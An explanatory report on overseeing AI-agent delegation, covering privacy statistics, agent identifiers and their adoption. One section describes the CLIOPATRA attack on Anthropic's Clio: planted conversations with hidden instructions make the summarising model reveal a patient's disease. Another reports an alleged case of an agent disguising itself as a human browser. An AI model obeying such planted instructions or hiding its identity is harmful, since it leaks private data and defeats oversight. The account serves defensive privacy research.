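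Suppose three shops each record 1,000 agent purchases in a month. At each shop, one customer accounts for 500 purchases and 500 others account for one each, so each shop's records contain 501 pseudonyms. The shops recorded 3,000 purchases in total, but the pseudonyms could represent the same 501 customers at all three shops, 1,503 different customers, or any number in between.

How concentrated the purchases are depends mostly on the largest customers. If they are all one company, it made half of the purchases, and if they are three companies, each made a sixth. Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each participant's percentage share and adding the results. This gives about 2,500 for one company and, if no customer used more than one shop, about 835 for three. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

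| Question | One pseudonym everywhere | A different pseudonym at each shop | A shared code that changes monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many purchases? | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| How many customers? | Exact number | Between 501 and 1,503 | Exact number for the month |
| What share did the largest customer have? | Exact share | Between a sixth and a half | Exact share for the month |
| Do the same people delegate more each year? | Yes or no | Known only within each shop | Unknown |
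| Who could follow a customer between shops? | Shops that compare records | Nobody, from the pseudonyms alone | Anyone who collects the codes, for a month |

Secure aggregation lets companies add up their figures without revealing them. Two shops could agree on a random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts. If every pair of shops does this, each figure looks meaningless, but the random numbers cancel out in the total. This protects commercial secrets but does not prevent double-counting. If three shops each report 501 customers, the total is 1,503 even if they are the same 501 people.

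The shops can use more elaborate cryptography to count their distinct customers if they all record the same identifier, such as an email address. Each shop encrypts its list with its own secret key, and the other two shops then add their own layers of encryption. With a suitable method, the order of the layers does not matter, so the same address always produces the same code. A statistician can count the distinct codes without seeing an address. The shops could also attach encrypted purchase totals, combine those with the same code, and publish only the largest customer's share.

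Secure aggregation in this wider sense can therefore recover both measures, but only if the records can be linked inside the calculation. If the shops held only unrelated pseudonyms, the identity provider that issued them would have to take part. Someone with three email addresses would still count as three customers, and shops that pooled their keys could test whether a given address was on another shop's list.

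A survey may be good enough for some purposes. If a representative sample of customers had used agents at two of the three shops on average, the 1,503 pseudonyms would represent about 750 people. But the survey would probably miss the one company that made half the purchases.

### Adding noise to a total

Exact totals can also reveal information about individuals. If a town reports 41 residents who use agents to manage their debts, and 42 after the woman moves there, her new neighbours may draw the right conclusion. Differential privacy prevents them from being sure by adding random noise to the total. Its guarantee compares the chance of any published result with and without one person's data:

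P(result with her data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without her data)

The same limit applies the other way round. A smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so her data can make a result at most 1.65 times as likely. A neighbour who thought there was a 50 per cent chance that she was in the data could be at most about 62 per cent sure after seeing the result.

The amount of noise depends on how much one person can change the total. A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution whose scale is one person's largest possible contribution divided by ε. The standard deviation is √2 times the scale.

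- If the total counts one action per user, the scale is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, and the standard deviation is about 2.8.
- If one user may contribute 1,000 actions, the scale is 1,000 ÷ 0.5 = 2,000, and the standard deviation is about 2,800.

The first standard deviation is about 0.03 per cent of a total of 10,000 actions, while the second is 28 per cent. Neither would matter much for a national total of 100 million, but a breakdown by town or occupation could become useless.

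The statistician could lower the standard deviation of the noise to about 28 by counting at most ten actions per user. But suppose 9,990 people take one action each and ten people take 1,000 each. The true total is 19,990, and the capped total is 10,090. The cap leaves out almost half of the activity, all of it from the people who delegate most.

Even the cap requires records to be linkable. If three services each count one action per user and cannot match their users, one person may contribute three actions, so the noise has to be three times as large. Repeated publication also weakens the guarantee. If a government published a total every week with ε = 0.5, the weekly ε values would add up to 26 over a year, which is too high for a useful guarantee. To keep the whole year within 0.5, it would have to raise the standard deviation of the noise in each weekly total from 2.8 to about 147.

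A government could avoid the worst of this by treating companies and individuals differently. It could require companies whose agents take many actions to report their totals openly, as large traders do to regulators, and add noise only to individuals' totals. Chan and colleagues likewise suggest that visibility into business uses of agents may matter more than into personal ones.

### Clio and its successors

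AI companies already try to learn what people do with their products without reading individual conversations. In December 2024 Anthropic published Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations". Willison described its main idea as having Claude summarise and group conversations, so that private details are gone before a person sees the results. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, set out four main stages:

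1. A small language model describes each conversation, for instance by what the user asked for, under instructions to leave out personal details.
2. Software groups similar descriptions and discards groups with too few conversations or users.
3. A larger model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a two-sentence summary.
4. Another model grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, where 3 or more is acceptable.

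Each stage makes a leak less likely, but none sets a mathematical limit on leaks, as ε does. To test these protections, Annamalai and colleagues attacked their own copy of Clio. They mixed invented medical conversations into 1,000 real chats from a public collection. The attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the patient's disease.

If Clio discards groups with fewer than 50 conversations, the attacker submits 49 fake ones that resemble the patient's. The group survives only if the patient's conversation joins it, so a rule meant to hide her lets the attacker detect her conversation. The fake conversations also contain hidden instructions for the summarising model to name her disease.

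When the copy ran on Claude models, the best version of the attack found the right disease for 39 of 100 patients. A language model that guessed from the known facts alone was right for 22. A more cautious version of the attack, which answered only when a summary named a disease, gave answers for 17 patients and was right every time. On Alibaba's Qwen models, for which Clio's instructions were not designed, the cautious version answered for 65 patients and was almost always right.

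The attack became much less effective as the number of chats grew. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the cautious version worked for 26 patients when there were 1,000 chats but only two when there were 100,000. Anthropic also runs the system on a sample of conversations, so the patient's conversation might not be included. A mass attack on the live system therefore looks impractical, but the two patients would have lost their privacy completely. Annamalai and colleagues tested the grading stage separately and concluded that it was unreliable and missed major leaks.

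Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to some outsiders. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in spring 2026 in which Stanford, Oxford and METR designed their own studies of Claude usage. Anthropic sampled about 250,000 conversations for each institution, and its staff checked every group's results before sharing them. Auditors tried to identify users and failed.

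Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider someone who plants conversations, even though wider access gives researchers and their acquaintances more opportunity to do so. Staff might also miss a disguised attack. In one version, the summary looked like a request for a paper on the link between covid-19 and some disease, and the attacker read the disease from it. With Claude models this worked for 25 patients, nearly as many as the undisguised attack.

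Anthropic acknowledged the general risk when the researchers reported it and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. The researchers doubt these measures are enough without a formal privacy guarantee, which they say a system called URANIA provides. Tighter access would also limit the independent research that the pilot was meant to allow. A formal guarantee would avoid this problem, but the noise added to the totals could hide tasks that only a few people delegate.

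### Who controls the records

Even a perfect filter would protect users only from people who see its output and nothing else. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, the company also runs a version of Clio for safety work whose results it can link to individual accounts. Only a few authorised staff may see these results. There are good reasons to trace an account used to plan a cyberattack, but being able to do so makes users' anonymity depend on Anthropic's rules about who may see which data.

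The company that holds the records also decides which questions outsiders can investigate. Anthropic paid for the pilot's runs on its data and excluded data from its Team, Enterprise and API customers. The three institutions therefore could not study the agents that other companies build on Claude, which are an important part of delegation.

Deployers' records make it easier for governments to monitor people. Without agents, an official who wanted to know what someone bought would have to ask each shop, but the deployer of that person's agent may have a record of every purchase. Chan and colleagues have a similar concern about the companies that rent out computing power. Because a handful of them dominate the market, monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. These companies may also have weak security, which could let thieves steal the same information.

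A combined database for aggregate oversight would be a more tempting target than any one company's records. It could store activity under codes and leave the names with other organisations, as the Consolidated Audit Trail does, and a court could decide when to match names to codes. Misuse would then usually require several organisations to cooperate, though a government that controlled all of them could still match the records. Chan and colleagues also propose publishing information about government requests for data, which would at least let the public see how often officials asked.

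## Who adopts agent identifiers, and who does not

An agent ID can expose its user to tracking, while most of its benefits go to others. When the woman's agent orders her boots, the ID helps the shop decide whether to trust the agent and helps an investigator if something goes wrong, but she receives the same boots with or without it. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and colleagues therefore expect users and deployers to show IDs mainly where governments, service providers or other businesses reward or require them.

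A shop that insists on IDs may also lose sales. Suppose it receives 1,000 agent orders a day and only 100 come with an ID. Of the other 900, 882 are honest and earn the shop £5 each, while 18 are fraudulent and cost it £60 each. If the shop refuses all 900, it avoids £1,080 of fraud but gives up £4,410 of profit. Assuming the fraudsters stay away, the shop comes out ahead only if enough honest users get an ID that it loses fewer than 216 of the 882 honest orders, or about a quarter. Whether a shop can afford to demand IDs therefore depends on how easily honest users can get them.

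Users have little reason to get an agent ID that only one shop accepts. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues point out that IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, whereas tools for supervising an agent or undoing its mistakes help even the first company to adopt them. A company that identifies its own agents on its own systems avoids this problem because it both issues and checks the IDs, so IDs will probably spread inside companies first.

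### Rewards, requirements and liability

Service providers can reward agents that identify themselves. They could offer a separate channel for agents, with simpler pages, faster responses and higher request limits. They could also let agents with an ID skip CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Amazon's cloud division took a similar approach in October 2025, when it introduced signed requests for its customers' browser agents and promoted them as a way to encounter fewer CAPTCHAs.

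A separate channel for agents is most attractive while they struggle with websites made for people. They were still struggling in January 2025, and Chan and colleagues warned that the opportunity to steer them to another channel might be brief. Browser agents have since become ordinary products, so a new channel has to be clearly better than the normal website.

Providers could also build the ID requirement into plugins, the software that connects an agent to a service, but anyone can write a plugin that doesn't require one. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest restricting the service itself, for example by limiting how many requests it accepts from a visitor without an ID. A limit too high for a human shopper to notice could still seriously hinder an agent that sends thousands of requests.

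Large companies could refuse to deal with unidentified agents, which would push their suppliers and customers to identify theirs. Digital platforms may be even more important for identity binding. Delivery and ride-hailing companies already verify their drivers, partly to make customers feel safer. Some freelancers on the job platform Upwork appear to use AI, and clients might hire them more readily if they knew a real person was responsible. Platforms also want to keep out people who open many fake accounts. These incentives don't give platforms a reason to publish how much of the work AI does.

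Voluntary schemes can attract untrustworthy applicants. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman, who found that websites with a privacy certificate from the company TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than websites without one. A dishonest site may gain more from a certificate than an already trusted site does. Agent IDs could have the same problem if issuers did not check the information in them.

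Governments could require IDs. Chan and colleagues would limit the requirement to services that let an agent have a large effect, such as those that make big payments or contact people by phone or message. They consider a universal requirement premature because IDs impose burdens and their wider effects are uncertain. But a narrow mandate would do less for aggregate oversight. If it covered only payments above £1,000, it would miss the woman's boots and most of the other small purchases that contribute to cumulative delegation.

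The law can also reduce liability for those who comply. Under US copyright law, a website that hosts uploads can avoid paying damages for its users' infringements if it meets several conditions, including registering a contact for complaints with the Copyright Office. A legislature could similarly limit the damages a deployer owes if its agents carry valid IDs. The proposed A-corp registry already includes such an incentive, because owners who register would normally risk only what they had invested.

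Card companies have instead penalised non-adoption. From October 2015, the cost of counterfeit-card fraud in American shops generally fell on whichever of the bank or the shop had not adopted chip technology. This seems a better model for agents than reducing liability for deployers that use IDs. Reduced liability would leave some victims with less compensation, and a deployer could attach IDs without making its agents any safer. Making the party without IDs pay for fraud that IDs would have prevented would not reduce victims' compensation, though someone would have to decide which frauds IDs would have prevented.

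### How HTTPS became normal

The main precedent is HTTPS, the protocol for secure web connections. A website obtains a certificate that confirms its domain name, and the visitor's browser uses the certificate to set up an encrypted connection. As Chan and colleagues note, HTTPS became the norm without central enforcement, because awareness of its benefits grew and browser makers, search engines and campaigners pushed for it.

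Google began to rank HTTPS sites slightly higher in its search results in 2014, and its Chrome browser labelled all other sites "not secure" from July 2018. From 2015, the non-profit Let's Encrypt removed most of the cost of HTTPS by issuing free certificates, with software that could obtain and renew them automatically. According to its own figures, the share of web pages that people loaded over HTTPS rose from 58 per cent in June 2017 to 81 per cent in February 2020, when it issued its billionth certificate. By then it served about 192 million websites with 13 full-time staff and an annual budget of about $3.35 million, or less than two cents per site.

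Browser warnings and free certificates probably reinforced each other. Browser makers could hardly have warned people away from sites without certificates while most of the web lacked them, and many small sites would not have bothered with a free certificate if nobody had asked for one. A shop that wants agent IDs is in a similar position, since refusing unidentified agents is practical only once honest users can easily comply.

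The comparison is also weaker because a few companies make nearly all browsers, so one change to Chrome affected websites everywhere. With agent IDs, the visitor presents the credential and each website decides whether to check it. Intermediaries could partly fill the browser makers' role. Cloudflare, for example, handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites and can check visitors for them.

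A free certificate also reveals little about who owns a website. Let's Encrypt checks only that the applicant controls the domain name, so a scammer can get a certificate too. An equivalent issuer for agents could make it cheap to prove that two requests came from the same agent, but it would not stop one person from obtaining a thousand IDs. HTTPS is therefore an encouraging precedent for premise 1 but provides little evidence about premise 2.

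Other internet security standards have spread much more slowly. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which addresses they can reach, and any network can make a false announcement. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube at home accidentally took it down worldwide. Yet Chan and colleagues report that networks have been slow to adopt a verifiable version of the protocol. They explain that leaving a common protocol may bring benefits only once enough others have left it too. Internet users also see no warning like Chrome's label when their provider accepts unverified routes.

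Adoption of agent IDs could resemble that of HTTPS if a few intermediaries check the IDs and visibly reward agents that comply. If every shop has to act alone, adoption will probably be slow, as it has been for secure routing.

### Adoption by late 2026

Identity products for use inside companies are the furthest along. Google Cloud gives each agent an identity tied to the environment it runs in, so a stolen credential does not work elsewhere. Alibaba Cloud manages agent identities from prototype to deployment. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID is similar, and Kroehl describes it as limited to a single enterprise. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the payments company Block uses a full set of workload identity standards in production.

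Companies had a strong reason to buy such products even before agents became common, because they already had many non-human identities to manage, such as those of programs and devices. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million of these identities, which found 144 for every human identity in the companies it covered. However, only about a fifth of organisations in a survey they cite treated agents as having their own identities. The records these products create help a company control access and investigate mistakes, but they stay with the company and its cloud provider.

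In February 2026 the cybersecurity centre of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. Otsuka and colleagues list its five topics: authenticating agents, deciding what each may do, making actions hard to deny later, defending against malicious instructions, and governance. None of these is measuring how much people delegate. Otsuka and colleagues also found no guidance in the paper that a company could put into practice. A separate NIST initiative, begun the same month, aims to develop standards that let different companies' systems work together. Such standards could make it easier to compile records across providers.

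Singapore has gone further in saying what organisations should do. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, calls for identity management that tracks each agent's behaviour and establishes who is accountable for it. The framework is guidance based on principles, as Otsuka and colleagues describe it, although Kroehl writes that it "requires" a verifiable identity for each agent. Singapore's cybersecurity agency separately advises organisations to keep a registry of trusted agents and give those agents credentials that soon expire. Each organisation would keep its own registry, so the public would not see a total across them unless the national registry that Singapore was considering in November went ahead.

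Signed web requests let a website confirm which company's agent is visiting. ChatGPT's agent signs each request it sends to a website, and Cloudflare uses the same underlying standard in a scheme called Web Bot Auth. The signature usually identifies the operator, not the individual instance, so a shop can count visits from ChatGPT's agent but can't tell from the signature whether two visits served the same person. Websites adopt the scheme mainly to decide which agents to admit, but better identification would also improve the statistics Cloudflare already publishes about AI bots, including the share of their requests prompted by users.

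Payment networks have a direct interest in knowing which purchases agents make, because they handle the disputes. In April 2025, Mastercard announced Agent Pay, which uses registered agents and special payment tokens. Visa followed in October with its Trusted Agent Protocol, in which an agent sends the shop a signed message that it has come to buy something for a customer. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, uses signed statements to record what the user authorised.

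These schemes could yield the most useful public information. If the card networks mark agent payments consistently, they could report what share of all card payments agents make. A statistics office that already receives figures from payment companies, as the UK's does, would only have to ask for one more breakdown. The figure would still leave out payments made by agents that type in a customer's card number as the customer would.

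Europe's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the duty applies from August 2026. If the woman's agent telephones a shop, the person who answers should learn that the caller is an AI system, but need not learn which system it is or whose. If the agent only exchanges data with the shop's software, there is no one to inform. Chan and colleagues suggest that identifiers could form part of this disclosure, which would let an investigator trace the agent.

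None of the laws that Otsuka and colleagues describe in the EU, the United States, China, Japan and Singapore requires an ID for every agent instance. The United States had no federal law on AI identity when they wrote in April 2026, and Japan's AI law imposes no obligations or penalties. China has the most extensive official records. It requires providers to register public generative AI services, and it requires labels that link AI-generated content to the system that produced it. In 2026 its internet regulator also called for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, capabilities and certification. Such a platform would help people check an agent, but a list of products would not show how many tasks those products carry out.

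| Scheme | What it identifies | Main use | What the public could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud identity products | Agents inside a company | Access control and audits | Nothing unless the company reports it |
| NIST's concept paper | Nothing yet | Groundwork for guidance | Nothing directly |
| Singapore's framework | An organisation's agents | Accountability inside the organisation | Nothing directly |
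| Signed web requests | Usually the agent's operator | Deciding which visitors to admit | Agents' share of web traffic |
| Payment schemes | Agents that make payments | Preventing fraud and settling disputes | Agents' share of payments |
| EU disclosure duty | The presence of AI | Informing the person involved | No totals |
| China's proposed platform | Agents and their developers | Checking an agent | Which agents are available |

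IDs are spreading mainly as a form of access control, as the incentives would suggest. Signed requests and payment schemes also produce data that could support national statistics, because they cross company boundaries. But a shop or card network only needs an ID to decide whether to approve a transaction. Publishing totals brings it little benefit and may help its competitors, so governments will probably have to ask for the figures or pay for them.

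### Agents without a deployer

A person who runs an agent on her own computer has no deployer to give it an ID. Such self-hosted agents are capable enough to matter for oversight. By mid-2026, estimates put the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run themselves, had also spread very quickly by then.

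If services required IDs that were hard to obtain, people who run their own agents would have to give up those services or switch to a deployer. Chan and colleagues suggest a free issuer, modelled on Let's Encrypt, that works with common agent software. They leave the details open, including how the issuer would verify an agent. Let's Encrypt can automatically check that someone controls a domain name, but most people who run an agent at home have no domain, and no equally simple check could confirm what their agent is or how it behaves.

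A government-issued identity might be a better starting point. Otsuka and colleagues note that the technology behind the EU's digital identity wallets for citizens could be extended to authorising agents. Users could then show, without going through a deployer, that a real person was responsible for their agent. This would not help with people who chose a self-hosted agent to avoid being identified.

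### Agents that use pages made for people

An agent that can use a shop's ordinary website can pass as a human and avoid any requirement that applies only to agents. CAPTCHAs are unreliable, and an agent that works suspiciously fast can slow down. Chan and colleagues suggest that a service could watch suspected agents more closely, or limit what they can do, instead of refusing them outright.

The milder response makes sense because even a good test wrongly flags many people when most visitors are human. Suppose a shop receives 100,000 human visitors and 1,000 unidentified agents a day. A test that catches 90 per cent of the agents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the people would flag 900 agents and 1,000 people. Blocking everyone flagged would turn away more people than agents.

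A shop could instead ask people to prove that they are human and require an ID from any visitor that does not. This would be more reliable if people had a secure and private way to prove it, but it would shift the burden to shoppers who have never used an agent.

### Incompatible standards

Even when an agent carries an ID, a shop may not be able to read it. Otsuka and colleagues find that commercial products use incompatible credential formats, rely on different authorities and represent delegation differently. A shop might have to support several systems, and a statistician would have to work out which entries across them described the same agent.

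Chan and colleagues worry that some agent developers could refuse to recognise reputations that agents earned in a rival's system, much as a restaurant cannot move its reviews from Yelp to Google. Users would then have a reason to stay with the largest developer even if a smaller one had better agents. The EU's Digital Markets Act has encouraged large messaging services to work with smaller ones, but it is unclear whether similar rules could apply to agent IDs.

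National rules may also conflict. Otsuka and colleagues warn that an agent that meets the EU's transparency requirements may still break China's labelling rules. They doubt that harmonising laws alone can resolve this, because countries disagree about what the rules are for. China, for instance, concentrates on attributing content and registering services, while the EU's requirements are mainly meant to inform the people who deal with AI.

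### Amazon and Perplexity

A dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity shows why a deployer might not want its agents to identify themselves. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop for her. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California, alleging that Comet disguised its agent as a person using Chrome. Amazon argued that such agents should operate openly and respect a shop's decision whether to allow them.

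Perplexity replied that its agent acts for the customer with her permission, so it should have the same access she has and need not identify itself separately. It also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising business, since an agent that goes straight to the right product doesn't look at adverts.

In March 2026 the judge granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. She treated a customer's permission to use an account as separate from Amazon's permission to enter its systems, and found strong evidence that Comet had only the first. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month. Neither decision settled who was right.

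Amazon and Perplexity both have reasonable arguments. Amazon cannot protect customers from faulty agents, or exclude ones that cause trouble, if it can't tell agents from people. But Amazon also has its own AI shopping tools, and could use an ID to exclude a rival's agent that had done nothing wrong. Perplexity therefore has a good commercial reason to keep its agent unidentified, even if an ID would cost little.

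A final victory for Amazon would strengthen shops' power to require agents to identify themselves, but would not by itself give agents a reason to comply. If shops refuse every agent that identifies itself, honest deployers lose customers to dishonest ones, and the shops' records become less complete. A fairer arrangement would let shops demand an ID and limit harmful behaviour, provided they apply the same rules to their own agents as to everyone else's, which would remove Perplexity's main reason for not identifying its agents.

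### Would IDs create new gatekeepers?

Critics can object that ID requirements would give a few companies control over who may use the web. Chan and colleagues raise a version of this concern themselves. If agents with IDs deal mostly with one another, agents without them could be severely disadvantaged, and users might have to accept the privacy risks of IDs to avoid being left out. Large developers would find it easiest to get others to recognise their IDs, because they already have networks of business partners.

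According to Kroehl, the problem arises in closed spaces such as marketplaces, where whoever sets the admission rules can apply them in secret. A marketplace might publish a rule that admits any agent with a valid ID and then reject a competitor's agents anyway. The public recalculation he proposes could expose such favouritism but would not force the marketplace to stop.

Free issuers of agent IDs may not stop companies from charging for entry, because power can remain with whoever decides which issuers to trust. Let's Encrypt provides free certificates to much of the web on a small budget, but browser makers decide which issuers their software trusts. When Let's Encrypt began, it relied on an established issuer to vouch for its certificates until browsers trusted it directly. If a few intermediaries checked agent IDs for most websites, they would have similar power over issuers, and a free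 ID would be of little use to someone whose issuer they did not accept.

The stronger reply is to keep mandates narrow. If only large payments and calls to strangers required an ID, a person with a self-hosted agent could still use it to read websites, compare prices and make small purchases. Chan and colleagues recommend that services keep admitting agents without IDs, perhaps with lower limits, while they experiment. But services may go further than the law requires, because refusing every unidentified agent is simpler than deciding which requests are risky. A mandate would therefore also need to define where services may not demand an ID.
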